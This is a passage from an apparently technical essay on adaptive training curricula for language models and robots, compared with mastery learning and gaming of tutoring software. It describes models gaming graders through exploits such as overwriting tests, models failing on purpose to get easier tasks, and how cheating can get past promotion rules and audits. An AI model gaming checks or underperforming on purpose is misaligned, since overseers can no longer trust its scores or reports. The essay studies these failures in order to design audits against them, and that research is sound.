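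The curriculum starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion counts for half the reward, and the older ones share the rest. Motwani and colleagues chose the 100-step interval after training models on single criteria. In those runs, performance on the criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Adding a new criterion at that point is meant to capture the benefit of the previous one before the model starts to overfit to it.

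They also changed the reward. A frozen copy of the original model compared stories in pairs rather than scoring each one separately, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. On one fiction benchmark, the full method won 73.9% of comparisons with the untrained model, against 57.5% for the fixed rubric with ordinary scores. Paired comparisons without the curriculum won 69.6%, and the curriculum without paired comparisons won 55.7%. Most of the improvement in fiction therefore came from the new reward. In a separate experiment on health advice, the curriculum contributed more. The fixed rubric improved the score by 8.3%, the curriculum with ordinary scores by 13.4%, and the full method by 14.6%.

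The order of the criteria made little difference, since three random orders scored between 73.9% and 81.0% on the fiction benchmark. Dropping criteria at random also raised the fixed rubric's win rate, to 65.7%. A target that keeps changing may therefore be protecting the model, rather than a progression from easy to hard. Three professional annotators preferred the full method's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time, so the gains didn't come only from fooling the judge. But repetition and lower story quality are imprecise signs of reward hacking, and the study doesn't count exploits directly.

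The other study, a student project at Stanford, found that a curriculum can make a model worse. The students trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown for 250 steps. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. Training began with the easiest problems and added harder ones whenever the average reward passed 0.6. With GRPO, the curriculum improved accuracy by 5.5% over GRPO alone, to 71.6%. With RLOO, the same curriculum left the model worse than before reinforcement learning. The model repeated the reasoning and answer tags endlessly, which earned the 0.1 for format without any arithmetic.

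The students blame RLOO's lack of a limit on the size of each update, but their GRPO also differed from it in other ways, such as the division by the standard deviation. RLOO without the curriculum solved more than 60% of the problems at the first attempt, so the model could have received far more than 0.1 by solving problems honestly. The loops therefore seem better explained by an unstable training run that broke down than by the model learning a strategy with a higher reward. An average reward of 0.1 could not have triggered a promotion either, so the threshold would at least have kept the looping model from moving on to harder problems.

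## Rules for promotion and demotion

A promotion rule uses a model's score as evidence of skill, on the assumption that a model that passes a level can do what the level was meant to teach. Whether that assumption holds depends largely on what else could have produced the same score.

### RLVE's promotion rule

RLVE, a collection of 400 kinds of automatically generated problem by Zeng and colleagues, has a simple promotion rule. Each kind of problem has its own difficulty scale, starting at level 0. In sorting, for example, the list at level d has roughly 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers, or about 3 at level 0 and 20 at level 20.

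For each kind of problem, the program keeps a range of levels and draws every new problem from a random level in that range. It counts attempts and correct answers at the highest level only. After 128 attempts there (16 at each of eight problems), it calculates the accuracy. If the accuracy is at least 90%, the highest level rises by one. The counts then go back to zero, whether or not the model passed. The range holds at most four levels, so once it is full, each promotion also drops the easiest level. The program never lowers the highest level, but a model that struggles after a promotion still gets about three-quarters of its problems from levels it has passed.

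Resetting the counts keeps them current, which matters because estimates of difficulty become inaccurate as the model changes (Metaxas, 2026, *DARE*). But it also gives the model a new chance to pass by luck at every check. Passing requires at least 116 correct answers out of 128. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true accuracy of 85% has a 4% chance of passing each check and a 58% chance of passing at least one of 20. Lucky passes are probably more common in practice, since the 16 attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

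Zeng and colleagues compared this rule with fixed ranges of difficulty by training Qwen2.5-7B on sorting and on multiplication. With only levels 0 and 1, the model mastered every problem and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, few problems were at a useful difficulty, and the model learned slowly. The adaptive rule did about as well as, or better than, a fixed range of 0 to 20, even though some of the test problems came from that range.

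They then trained four models on 256 kinds of problem at once. After 400 steps, the highest level in use varied from 0 to 12, depending on the kind of problem. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all these levels, but models trained on it did worse on 50 kinds of problem not in the training set. The rule seems to help mainly by finding a suitable difficulty for each kind of problem separately, which would be very hard to do by hand.

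RLVE's best-known result comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Training it on all 400 kinds of problem raised its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points and took about 1,100 GPU-hours. Continuing the original training raised the average by 0.49 points and took 3,600 GPU-hours. The two runs used different problems as well as different curricula, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the promotion rule. Much of it probably came from the new problems, because Zeng and colleagues also found that models trained on more kinds of problem under the same rule did better on unfamiliar problems.

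RLVE is a favorable case for premise 3 because the model can't run code or edit tests. The gains on unfamiliar problems also suggest that passing a level reflected some general ability.

### Rules that move in both directions

An older rule from robotics can make training easier as well as harder. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe how OpenAI trained a hand to turn the faces of a cube. (Ordinary software worked out which turns to make.) The hand trained entirely in simulation, which never matches reality exactly, so the researchers varied conditions such as friction, gravity and the size of the cube. A program decided how widely to vary each condition, using a method called *automatic domain randomization*:

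1. Each condition starts with a single value, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. In about half of the simulated runs, the program picks one condition and sets it to the lower or upper end of its current range. The other conditions take random values within their ranges.
3. The program records how many goals the hand reaches before it drops the cube, runs out of time or reaches 50. A goal is a turn of one face or of the whole cube.
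4. After 240 runs at the same end of a range, the program takes the average. If it is 20 goals or more, that end moves outward by a small step. If it is 10 or fewer, the end moves inward. Otherwise it stays put.

The program tests the ends of each range, so good results under easy conditions can't hide poor results under extreme ones. The gap between 10 and 20 goals keeps small fluctuations from moving the range back and forth.

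On a simpler task, turning a plain block, this method learned much faster than training with fixed ranges, which was slower when the ranges were wider. On the Rubik's cube, the best version trained for months and, on the real hand, averaged 26.8 of the 43 goals needed for a full scramble. In ten trials, it completed at least half of the sequence six times and all of it twice. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the system completed half of the sequence twice and never finished it.

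The block experiments also show how a training score can mislead. Akkaya and colleagues trained one version with hand-tuned ranges and another with automatic ones, each for about 14 days. In simulation, the hand-tuned version averaged 42.5 goals out of 50 and the automatic version 40.5. Over ten trials on the real hand, the hand-tuned version averaged 2.7 and the automatic version 13.3. The simulated test used the conditions the hand-tuned version had trained on. A promotion rule based on that test would have passed both versions and ranked the worse one slightly higher, although neither had hacked its reward.

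*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) used a similar two-way rule for simulated walking robots. A robot moves to harder terrain if it walks off the edge of its eight-meter square, and to easier terrain if it covers less than half the distance its commands required. This rule has become standard for legged robots. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared a version of it with 13 other training methods on five simulated robots. That version was among the best methods in 13 of the 20 combinations of robot and test, more than any other. Training on random levels across the full range of difficulty was never among the best.

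For two of the robots, simply training on easy levels throughout did as well as the two-way rule on random terrain, but worse on types of terrain that were not in the training set:

| Robot | Test terrain | Easy levels only | Two-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | Random | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| Go1 | Unfamiliar types | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Barkour | Random | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| Barkour | Unfamiliar types | 28.3% | 42.8% |

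A check on random terrain alone would have missed the difference. The benchmark didn't test the rule without demotion, so it can't show how much demotion contributed.

The level a learner reaches is also a poor measure of ability. *LoComposition* (2026), a study of walking robots that uses the same kind of curriculum, warns that the level is only an internal measure of progress, because the same number means different things on stairs and on slopes. Similarly, level 12 in one RLVE problem is not comparable to level 12 in another.

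### How an exploit gets a model promoted

Suppose a model has an honest success rate of 0.4 and also has a replacement exploit that always works. If it uses the exploit in a share e of its attempts, its pass rate is e + (1 − e) × 0.4. This reaches 0.9 when

e = (0.9 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.833

At that point, the audited pass rate is (1 − 0.833) × 0.4, or 6.7%. RLVE's rule would promote the model even though it did the work properly in about one attempt in 15.

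| Honest success rate | Share of attempts that cheat when the pass rate reaches 90% | Audited pass rate at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 87.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 40% |

Cheating on this scale is realistic, since one of Wu and Tang's models ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts. (Pupils who game tutoring software can move up without learning in much the same way.)

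Raising the pass mark makes the problem worse if the honest success rate stays the same. To reach a pass rate of 99%, a model with an honest success rate of 0.4 has to cheat in 98.3% of its attempts, and its audited pass rate falls to 0.7%. A higher pass mark screens out honest models that are still learning, but a model can meet it by cheating more often.

### What a promotion rule should measure

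The pass rate alone doesn't show how often a model cheats. Testing with the loophole closed gives an estimate of the honest success rate, p, but not of e, the rate at which the model cheats when the loophole is open. The audited pass rate, (1 − e)p, depends on both. It can't be higher than p or 1 − e, so an audited pass rate of 90% means that the honest success rate is at least 90% and that the model cheats in at most 10% of its attempts.

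This guarantee holds only if the audit checks more than the grader does. In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, a language model has to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code and write out the 12-digit result, but the grader checks only the last two digits. A model that had learned to convert only the final digit could pass every time, and it could also pass any audit that checked only those two digits.

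*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) reduces the work of auditing by running a stronger grader only on attempts that the ordinary grader has passed. The paper uses these audits to correct rewards, but the same approach works for promotion decisions. Multiplying the ordinary grader's pass rate by the share of audited passes that are genuine estimates the audited pass rate.

Heavy cheating takes few checks to detect this way. In the example above, only 7.4% of the passes are genuine, so checking one random pass reveals the cheating about 93% of the time. Light cheating takes many more checks. Suppose a rule allows promotion only if an audit approves every pass in a random sample, and the audit catches every exploit but wrongly rejects 2% of honest passes.

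| Passes audited | Chance of promoting a model that cheats in 10% of its passes | Chance of promoting an honest model | Average number of checks before an honest model is promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 98% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 53% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 28% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 8% | 67% | 1.5 |
| 30 | 2% | 55% | 1.8 |

With few audits, models that cheat occasionally get promoted, but adding audits makes honest models wait longer, and each extra check may take another 128 attempts at a level they have already mastered. Allowing a few rejections would shorten the wait, but the rule would then need more audits to be equally strict about cheating. Repeated checks also give a cheating model more chances to be promoted. With 20 audits per check, the model that cheats in 10% of its passes has a 57% chance of getting through at least one of ten checks. Keeping the results of earlier audits would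 reduce this risk.

These calculations assume that the audit remains reliable as the model changes, and *Audit Where Hacks Pay* makes a similar assumption about its stronger grader. The assumption is riskier when the audit affects rewards, because training then reinforces any exploit that the audit misses. If the audit only decides promotion, training pushes the model less toward fooling it, because an individual attempt earns no reward for passing.

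An audit that only decides promotion doesn't stop the cheating, because a model that fails stays at a level where the loophole is open, and training keeps rewarding the exploit. Someone has to repair the task, or the audit has to change the rewards as well. One design in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* audits each pass with a fixed probability and increases the penalty to make up for the passes it skips. For example, if a pass earns 1 and the program audits one pass in ten, a caught exploit has to get −9 for exploits to earn 0 on average, since the other nine each earn 1.

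### What demotion can fix

Promotion can suddenly make an exploit much more attractive. Suppose a model succeeds honestly 90% of the time at one level and 10% of the time at the next, and the same replacement exploit works at both. Promotion raises the exploit's normalized lead from 0.33 to 3. Demotion returns it to 0.33, and the model can again earn most of its rewards honestly.

However, demotion has to happen before the exploit spreads. If the rule demotes a model when its pass rate falls below 30%, this model can avoid demotion by cheating in just over 22% of its attempts. The rule would then demote a struggling honest model but not a cheating one. Demotion should therefore also depend on the audited pass rate.

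Some curricula adjust difficulty continuously, without separate levels. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) describes AdaRFT, which sets a target difficulty and trains on the problems closest to it. The target rises when the average reward is high and falls when it is low, whereas a low competence score in AdaCuRL only delays the next set of problems. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), AdaRFT aims for an average reward of about 0.5. Like any curriculum that holds the pass rate steady, it would make the tasks harder if the model cheated.

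Designers can also make demotion slower than promotion. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) promotes a robot after three successes in a row but demotes it only after five failures in a row, so that it keeps practicing on harder stairs while successes are still rare. If attempts are independent, a robot that succeeds 40% of the time has a 55% chance of being promoted before it is demoted. For a language model that can exploit a loophole, slow demotion would prolong training on the tasks where legitimate attempts receive the least reward and the exploit's advantage over them is largest.

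Demotion also assumes that the easier level teaches what the model lacks. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes hand-designed curricula for depending heavily on prior knowledge of how hard each task is and how well the learner should do.

A low pass rate doesn't show whether a task is too hard or broken. If 15% of the problems at a level are impossible, a model that solves all the others scores 85%. Under RLVE's rule, it would stay at that level until it passed a check by luck, with the same 4% chance per check as before. A rule with demotion might demote a model from a badly broken level, promote it again once it did well on easier tasks, and repeat the cycle indefinitely. This cycle is a warning sign, because practice should eventually help if the task is only hard. But on an impossible task, only exploits earn full reward,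 so the model may learn to cheat before anyone notices the pattern. Broken tasks are common enough in production that developers need to look for them directly.

### Failing on purpose

Even if failure leads to easier tasks that earn more reward, ordinary GRPO gives a model no direct credit for failing on purpose. Suppose two of eight attempts at a hard task succeed. The six failures each get an advantage of −0.58, so training makes them less likely. If the curriculum then moves the model to an easier task and seven of eight attempts succeed, GRPO compares those attempts only with each other, so none of their reward is credited to the earlier failures.

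This protection depends on how training assigns credit. If a single rollout contained several tasks, and failing one made the next easier, failing early could increase the total reward. The protection also depends on some attempts succeeding. If a model deliberately failed every attempt at a task, all the advantages would be zero, so training would neither correct nor reinforce the behavior.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study the broader problem of learners that change their own future inputs. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and show that changing the training method can reveal it.

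One test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 but raises its next reward by 1. Failing on purpose to get easier tasks would involve the same tradeoff. The researchers set the learning algorithm to optimize only the current reward, so the agent should never cooperate, and with plain reinforcement learning it almost never did.

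Agents often cooperated when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. A learner that had just cooperated was receiving the benefit, so it scored higher than its rivals and was more likely to be copied. Even without a population, the Q-learning algorithm settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperating tends to coincide with a high reward, and the algorithm wrongly treated that reward as an effect of the current action.

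A remedy that Krueger and colleagues call context swapping moves learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefits from each sacrifice. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain reinforcement learning in most settings, though cooperation remained as high as 20% in one setting with ten learners. Context swapping didn't work well in their simulation of a news recommendation system.

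A developer who trains several models with an adaptive curriculum and keeps the one with the highest training reward could create the same incentive, because a model that slipped back to easy tasks would look better than one that moved on to hard ones. Rudin and colleagues ran into this problem with their walking robots. They had to turn the curriculum off to compare training settings by total reward, since better robots moved to harder terrain and then earned less. Testing every model on the same fixed set of tasks avoids the problem, as long as the test doesn't reward an exploit.

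## Mastery learning in schools and tutoring software

Schools have long promoted pupils based on test results, and education researchers have argued since the 1980s about how well passing a test shows what a pupil has learned. Their studies of human learners test premise 3, that passing a level shows the learner has the skill.

### Bloom's cycle

Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, developed *mastery learning* in the late 1960s. He built on an idea of John Carroll's, as Rouhani (2017) recounts in *Can Group Instruction Facilitate Personalized Education?*. Carroll argued that nearly every pupil could reach the same standard with enough time and good teaching, whereas most people thought aptitude limited how much of a subject a pupil could learn. Bloom wanted to set one standard and let pupils take different amounts of time to reach it, unlike ordinary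 schooling, which gives everyone the same time and lets the results vary.

ASCD's *Lessons of Mastery Learning* describes a version in which teachers divide a course into units of a week or two. After teaching each unit, they test pupils to find out what they have and haven't learned. Pupils who miss the pass mark, typically 80%, get corrective teaching aimed at their mistakes and then take another test. They repeat this until they pass, then go on to the next unit. The class works as a group in Bloom's program, Learning for Mastery, while students move at their own pace in a rival program, Fred Keller's Personalized System of Instruction.

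Mastery learning has promotion but no demotion, in the terms used for model curricula. A pupil who fails a unit stays on it and gets extra help.

### The 2 sigma claim

In a 1984 essay, "The 2 Sigma Problem", Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations, or sigmas. That would lift an average pupil above 98% of those taught in an ordinary class. He estimated the effect of mastery learning without a tutor at one standard deviation. Education researchers call a difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations, an *effect size*.

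Paul von Hippel's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024) traced the claim to dissertations by two of Bloom's students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned pupils to ordinary lessons, lessons with mastery learning, or tutoring. Fourth and fifth graders studied probability for three weeks, and eighth graders studied cartography. On the final test, the tutored pupils did score about two standard deviations above the ordinary classes, and the mastery-learning pupils about 1.1 above.

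Von Hippel considers the experiments well designed but gives several reasons why the effects were so large. Anania and Burke chose topics new to the pupils and tested only those. Tutored pupils who scored below 80% or 90% on a quiz, depending on the study, got feedback and a second quiz with new questions. This added about an hour of teaching a week. The tutors also had special training. Since the mastery-learning classes had feedback and retests but no tutors, von Hippel attributes about half of the two sigmas to feedback and retesting.

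Other reviews found much smaller effects. In 1982, Cohen, Kulik and Kulik had already reported an average effect of 0.33 across 65 studies of tutoring, and only one of those studies reached two sigmas. A 2020 review of 96 randomized studies found an average of 0.37, and none reached two sigmas. In the 1982 review, the average effect was much larger on tests that the researchers had written for their own studies (0.84) than on standardized tests (0.27).

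### Kulik, Slavin and the choice of test

The same gap is central to a long dispute about mastery learning. Nintil's blog post *On Bloom's two sigma problem* reviews the research behind it in detail. In 1990, Kulik, Kulik and Bangert-Drowns combined 108 studies, mostly of college courses, and found an average effect of 0.52, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. The effect was 0.61 for less able students and 0.40 for more able ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

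Courses with stricter pass marks had larger effects, but the increase came mostly at the top of the scale. Raising the mark from 70% to 80% made little difference, whereas courses that required 91% to 100% did clearly better than those that required 81% to 90%. The kind of test mattered more than the pass mark. The average effect was about 0.5 on tests written by the teachers or experimenters, and 0.08 on standardized tests.

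Robert Slavin had reached a harsher verdict in 1987, although his own school program was based on mastery learning. He thought that averaging many weak studies gave a weak answer, so he set conditions that a study had to meet:

- It compared classes taught at the same time, instead of one year's class with the next.
- It adjusted for differences in what the pupils could do beforehand.
- It lasted at least four weeks.
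- It had at least two classes taught each way, so that one unusually good teacher could not decide the result.

Slavin also searched for unpublished studies, because journals may favor positive results. Seventeen studies qualified. In seven of them, the mastery classes had no extra teaching time and the tests went beyond what the unit tests covered. The median effect was about zero, and the largest was 0.25. In nine studies with tests of the taught material, the median was about 0.26. In four studies, the mastery classes had extra time, and the effect was also about zero. Most of the studies that tested pupils again weeks or months later found no significant difference.

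Bloom replied that pupils in a proper mastery program help each other with the corrective work, and that only one of those seven studies met this definition. He also preferred tests written for the course, because they cover exactly what the teachers set out to teach. Kulik and colleagues objected that Slavin had left out self-paced courses and most college students, while including some studies that had no mastery group at all. They then looked at 11 studies that both sides accepted, and got results close to Slavin's:

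| Review | Effect on tests written for the course or study | Effect on standardized or broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring: Cohen, Kulik and Kulik (1982) | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Mastery learning: Slavin (1987), equal teaching time | 0.26 | about 0 |
| Mastery learning: Kulik and colleagues (1990), all studies | about 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Mastery learning: Kulik and colleagues (1990), the 11 agreed studies | 0.36 to 0.45 | 0.09 |

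Slavin's exclusions roughly halved the effect on tests written for the course. His minimum study length of about a month removed the most studies, and it is a reasonable condition if the question is whether pupils gain anything that lasts. On standardized tests, though, both sides found almost no effect. By 1990, Slavin described the rest of the dispute as a question of values, since a teacher who cares most about a fixed set of objectives has good reason to use mastery learning.

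For premise 3, a gain that appears only on the program's own tests is a warning sign, because teaching to those tests would produce the same pattern. A teacher who knows the questions on the unit test can drill them until the class passes. Training against a fixed grader can raise a model's score in the same way.

But real learning can also produce this pattern. Suppose that a standardized test has 100 questions, ten of which are about the taught unit, and that mastery learning helps the average pupil answer one more of those ten. If scores on the ten questions have a standard deviation of 2, the effect on those questions is 0.5. If scores on the whole test have a standard deviation of 15, the effect on the whole test is only 0.07. These made-up figures give effects close to Kulik and colleagues' averages without any teaching to the test. Comparing a narrow test with a broad one therefore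 can't distinguish real learning from teaching to the test. A better check would use new questions about the same material, written by someone who hadn't seen the unit tests.

In 1976, Anderson, Scott and Hutlock compared mastery learning in mathematics with ordinary teaching in grades 1 to 6. On the researchers' own test, the effect size was 0.64 at the end of the course and 0.49 three months later. On a mathematics test from outside the project, it was negligible. A delayed retest on familiar questions would therefore have looked reassuring, even though the gain did not carry over to the outside test.

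More recent evidence has not resolved the question. In 2015, Jerrim and colleagues reported a randomized trial of the Mathematics Mastery program with over 5,000 London pupils in their first year of secondary school. The effect size of 0.06 was not statistically significant. However, classes in the program spent longer on each topic and then moved on even if some pupils hadn't mastered it, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of requiring a pass mark.

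The Education Endowment Foundation's *Mastery learning*, a British review last updated in September 2021, is more favorable. It covers 80 studies and estimates that pupils make five extra months of progress in a year. The foundation's *Teaching and Learning / Early Years Toolkit guide* (2025) equates this gain with an effect of 0.36 to 0.44. The foundation rates the security of the review's evidence as low because few of the studies are recent and many were not randomized.

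### How much the pass mark contributes

The foundation also reports that a high pass mark, usually 80% to 90%, seems important. That agrees with Kulik and colleagues' finding, but programs with strict pass marks may also differ in other ways, such as how much extra teaching they provide.

Some programs with a pass mark had almost no effect. In a 1983 review of individualized courses in secondary schools, the 26 studies of courses with a mastery requirement had an average effect of 0.05. Nintil tentatively attributes this to what pupils did after failing a unit. In Individually Prescribed Instruction, one of the main programs, they studied the same materials again, while Bloom's and Keller's programs gave them new materials designed for people who had failed the first time.

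Slavin suspected that much of the benefit of mastery learning came from the tests and feedback. He cited a study in which one group of pupils took regular tests followed by corrective lessons, while another group took the tests, heard what they had got wrong and moved on. The two groups did about equally well, and both did better than a class with fewer tests.

These results suggest that holding pupils back until they pass does little by itself. If the same is true of language models, giving a model new tasks that target its mistakes would help more than making it repeat a failed level or demoting it to tasks it has already seen.

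### How tutoring software decides that a pupil has passed

Tutoring software can apply a mastery rule to each pupil separately. How much pupils learn varies with how closely the software follows their work. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a 2011 review by VanLehn found an effect size of 0.76 for software that responds to each step of a solution, close to the 0.79 for human tutors, and 0.31 for software that responds only to the final answer. Most reinforcement learning on language models resembles the answer-only software, since the reward usually arrives at the end.

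The *cognitive tutors* that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed for school mathematics are of the first kind. They break a subject into small skills and estimate the probability that a pupil knows each one. The method, *knowledge tracing*, comes from work by Albert Corbett and John Anderson in the 1990s. It allows for the chance that a pupil who knows a skill makes a slip, or that one who doesn't know it guesses correctly.

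Let k be the current estimate that the pupil knows the skill. After a correct answer, the estimate becomes

k(1 − slip) / (k(1 − slip) + (1 − k) × guess)

The numerator is the probability that the pupil knows the skill and answers correctly, and the denominator is the total probability of a correct answer, whether by knowing the skill or by guessing. The program then raises the estimate slightly, because the pupil may have learned something from the problem. When the estimate reaches a threshold, commonly 95%, the program treats the skill as mastered.

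Suppose k starts at 30%, slips happen 10% of the time, guesses succeed 20% of the time, and each problem gives a pupil who lacks the skill a 10% chance of learning it. One correct answer raises the estimate to 69%, a second to 92% and a third to 98%, which is a pass. A wrong first answer would have lowered the estimate to 15%. If guesses succeed half the time, as on a true-or-false question, each correct answer is weaker evidence, and the pupil needs six in a row to pass.

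The method works only if the program assumes the right guessing rate. If it assumes 20% but the questions are true-or-false, a pupil who knows nothing and learns nothing would pass within ten problems more than half the time.

Exploits are a harder case. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the learner has the skill by (1 − slip) / guess, which is 4.5 with the first set of numbers. For a model that overwrites the tests whenever it can't solve a task, the guessing rate is effectively 1. The ratio is then 0.9, so a pass is slight evidence that the model lacks the skill, and no number of passes could justify promotion. A developer who kept the assumed guessing rate at 20% would promote this model after three passes. The true guessing rate also rises as an exploit spreads, so an estimate from early in training would soon be too low.

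### Gaming the system

Cognitive tutors give hints and eventually the answer, and some pupils exploit this. They might ask for hints in quick succession until the software gives the answer, or enter 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until it accepts one. Baker, Corbett and colleagues call this *gaming the system* in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), and distinguish it from cheating, which breaks a rule.

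The researchers watched 70 pupils, aged about 12 to 14, use a tutor on scatterplots for two class periods. An observer looked at one pupil at a time for 20 seconds, in an order fixed beforehand, while appearing to look at someone else. Gaming took up 3% of the observed time, and 24% of pupils were seen doing it at least once. The 24% is probably too low, because each pupil was observed only about eight times, and one who gamed 5% of the time would have been missed about two times in three. In *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008) estimate that 10% to 40% of pupils game at least some of the time, based on several tutoring systems.

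Each pupil also drew a scatterplot before and after using the tutor, without its hints. These tests worked as an audit, because pupils couldn't earn marks on them by gaming the software. The average score rose from 40% to 71%, so the tutor taught most pupils something. But pupils who gamed more scored lower on the final test, with a correlation of −0.38, or −0.34 after allowing for their first score and general achievement. Chatting with neighbors took up much more time than gaming but had no significant link with the final score.

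The eight pupils who gamed most had known very little to begin with:

| Group | Pupils | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed most | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, equally low first scores | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| All pupils never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, but with only eight heavy gamers, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The study was also observational, so it can't show that gaming caused the lower scores. Baker and colleagues suggest that some pupils may care more about finishing than learning, or may game on exactly the steps they find hardest. Boredom is a poor explanation, since heavy gamers spent no more time than their classmates on other distractions.

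Every heavy gamer started with a low score, which fits Premise 1, because honest work earned these pupils little. But three times as many pupils with equally low scores were never seen gaming. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* cites a year-long study of 22 algebra lessons in which features of the software explained more of the gaming than characteristics of the pupils did. Gaming was more common in lessons that were abstract, ambiguous or unclear.

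A mastery rule should catch this behavior, because cognitive tutors count only a correct first try as evidence of skill. A pupil who clicks through the hints on every problem would never pass. Baker and colleagues describe two ways such a pupil can still advance. The software eventually runs out of problems and repeats old ones, whose answers the pupil may remember. Teachers also reported moving pupils on to keep them from falling too far behind the class.

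Making the software harder to game may lead pupils to find new ways to game it, which designers would then have to block. Designers had removed the final hints that gave the answer, or added delays between hints, but in 2004 there was no conclusive evidence that this helped. Such changes can also hinder pupils who use hints well.

Researchers have since trained programs to detect gaming from records of what pupils click and type, using human judgments as labels, which makes a targeted response possible. According to the Global Learning Council's *Gaming the System*, Baker halved the frequency of gaming with a response that dealt with the material the pupil had gamed through. Telling pupils to stop is less effective. Baker recalls there that they typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away, though pupils in a colleague's laboratory stopped when asked. An audit that the learner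 can recognize may therefore miss some gaming.

### Pupils who never pass

A mastery rule can also keep a pupil practicing a skill without learning it. In 2013, Beck and Gong called this *wheel-spinning*, and counted a pupil as wheel-spinning on a skill if they had not mastered it after ten practice problems. This happened in about 31% of pupil-skill pairs in a cognitive tutor for algebra, and in 38% in ASSISTments, another mathematics program. The rule only assigned more problems of the same kind, which are unlikely to help a pupil who has not mastered the skill after ten.

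Rodrigo and Beck (2014), in *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, studied 116 pupils in the Philippines who used the scatterplot tutor. Wheel-spinning was associated with more gaming, and a causal analysis suggested that being stuck leads to gaming rather than the reverse. It also linked wheel-spinning to confusion but not to boredom. This is some of the better evidence for premise 1 in people, although the researchers inferred the direction statistically instead of changing how often pupils got stuck. Scooter the Tutor, which Baker had designed to respond to gaming, had no effect on wheel-spinning, so such a response may leave pupils just as stuck even if it discourages gaming.

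### From pupils to language models

Language models can get stuck in the same way on levels where a loophole may be the only source of reward. With a limit on attempts, like Beck and Gong's ten problems, the developer would at least know which levels to inspect.

The rates of gaming among pupils don't apply to reinforcement learning. Pupils have reasons to game, such as wanting to finish, and reasons not to, such as wanting to understand the subject, and most of those who struggled were never seen gaming. A pupil who finds a trick won't necessarily keep using it. In reinforcement learning, each success with an exploit tends to make the model more likely to use it again, so a rate of gaming that stays at 3% in a classroom could be only the starting rate in a training run.

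Slow learning is also less of a problem when training a model than when teaching a class. Slavin cited studies in which the slowest pupils needed 200% to 600% more time than the fastest to cover the same material. Holding everyone to a pass mark therefore means covering less of the course or making faster pupils wait. A model has no classmates to hold up, so extra practice mainly takes more computing. This weakens one of the main objections to mastery learning, at least for tasks without loopholes.

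The biggest difference may be that Bloom's pupils had a teacher or classmates to explain their mistakes, whereas a model in ordinary GRPO gets only a numerical reward after a failure. The worked solutions that Cai and colleagues gave their models are closer to corrective teaching, but most curricula for language models include nothing similar. Even the gains that mastery learning does produce in schools are therefore weak evidence that a promotion rule would work on its own.

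## Returning to earlier tasks

A learner that has passed a level may lose the skill later, or may never have had it. According to Premise 4, returning to earlier tasks helps with both problems, but the first calls for retraining, which can keep a skill from fading, and the second for retesting, which can show whether the skill was ever there. Under GRPO, retraining has an effect only if some attempts succeed and others fail, whereas a test is informative even if every attempt passes, as long as an exploit can't produce a pass.

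### Do skills fade during training?

A model can get worse at a task while it trains on others, because that training changes the parameters that produce its answers. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, looked for this effect in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They logged 1,275 cases in which the model returned to a problem it had previously solved in every attempt. It gave some wrong answers in 269 of them (21%).

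That figure probably overstates forgetting, because a perfect score is partly luck. A model that forgets nothing and has a 97% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will still fail at least once in 22% of visits with eight attempts.

In a controlled comparison, Qin and colleagues also trained copies of the same saved model, bringing back mastered problems either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. Copies with delayed review could solve fewer problems in all 16 attempts than the copy with immediate review, and the gap grew with the delay. The immediate-review copy had already practiced the problems again by the time they were compared, so the gap shows the benefit of early review more clearly than the speed of forgetting.

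Forgetting is probably a smaller problem in reinforcement learning than in training on worked solutions. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared the two across several tasks and model families, and found that reinforcement learning did well on the new task with substantially less forgetting. It attributed the difference mainly to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own current answers as training data.

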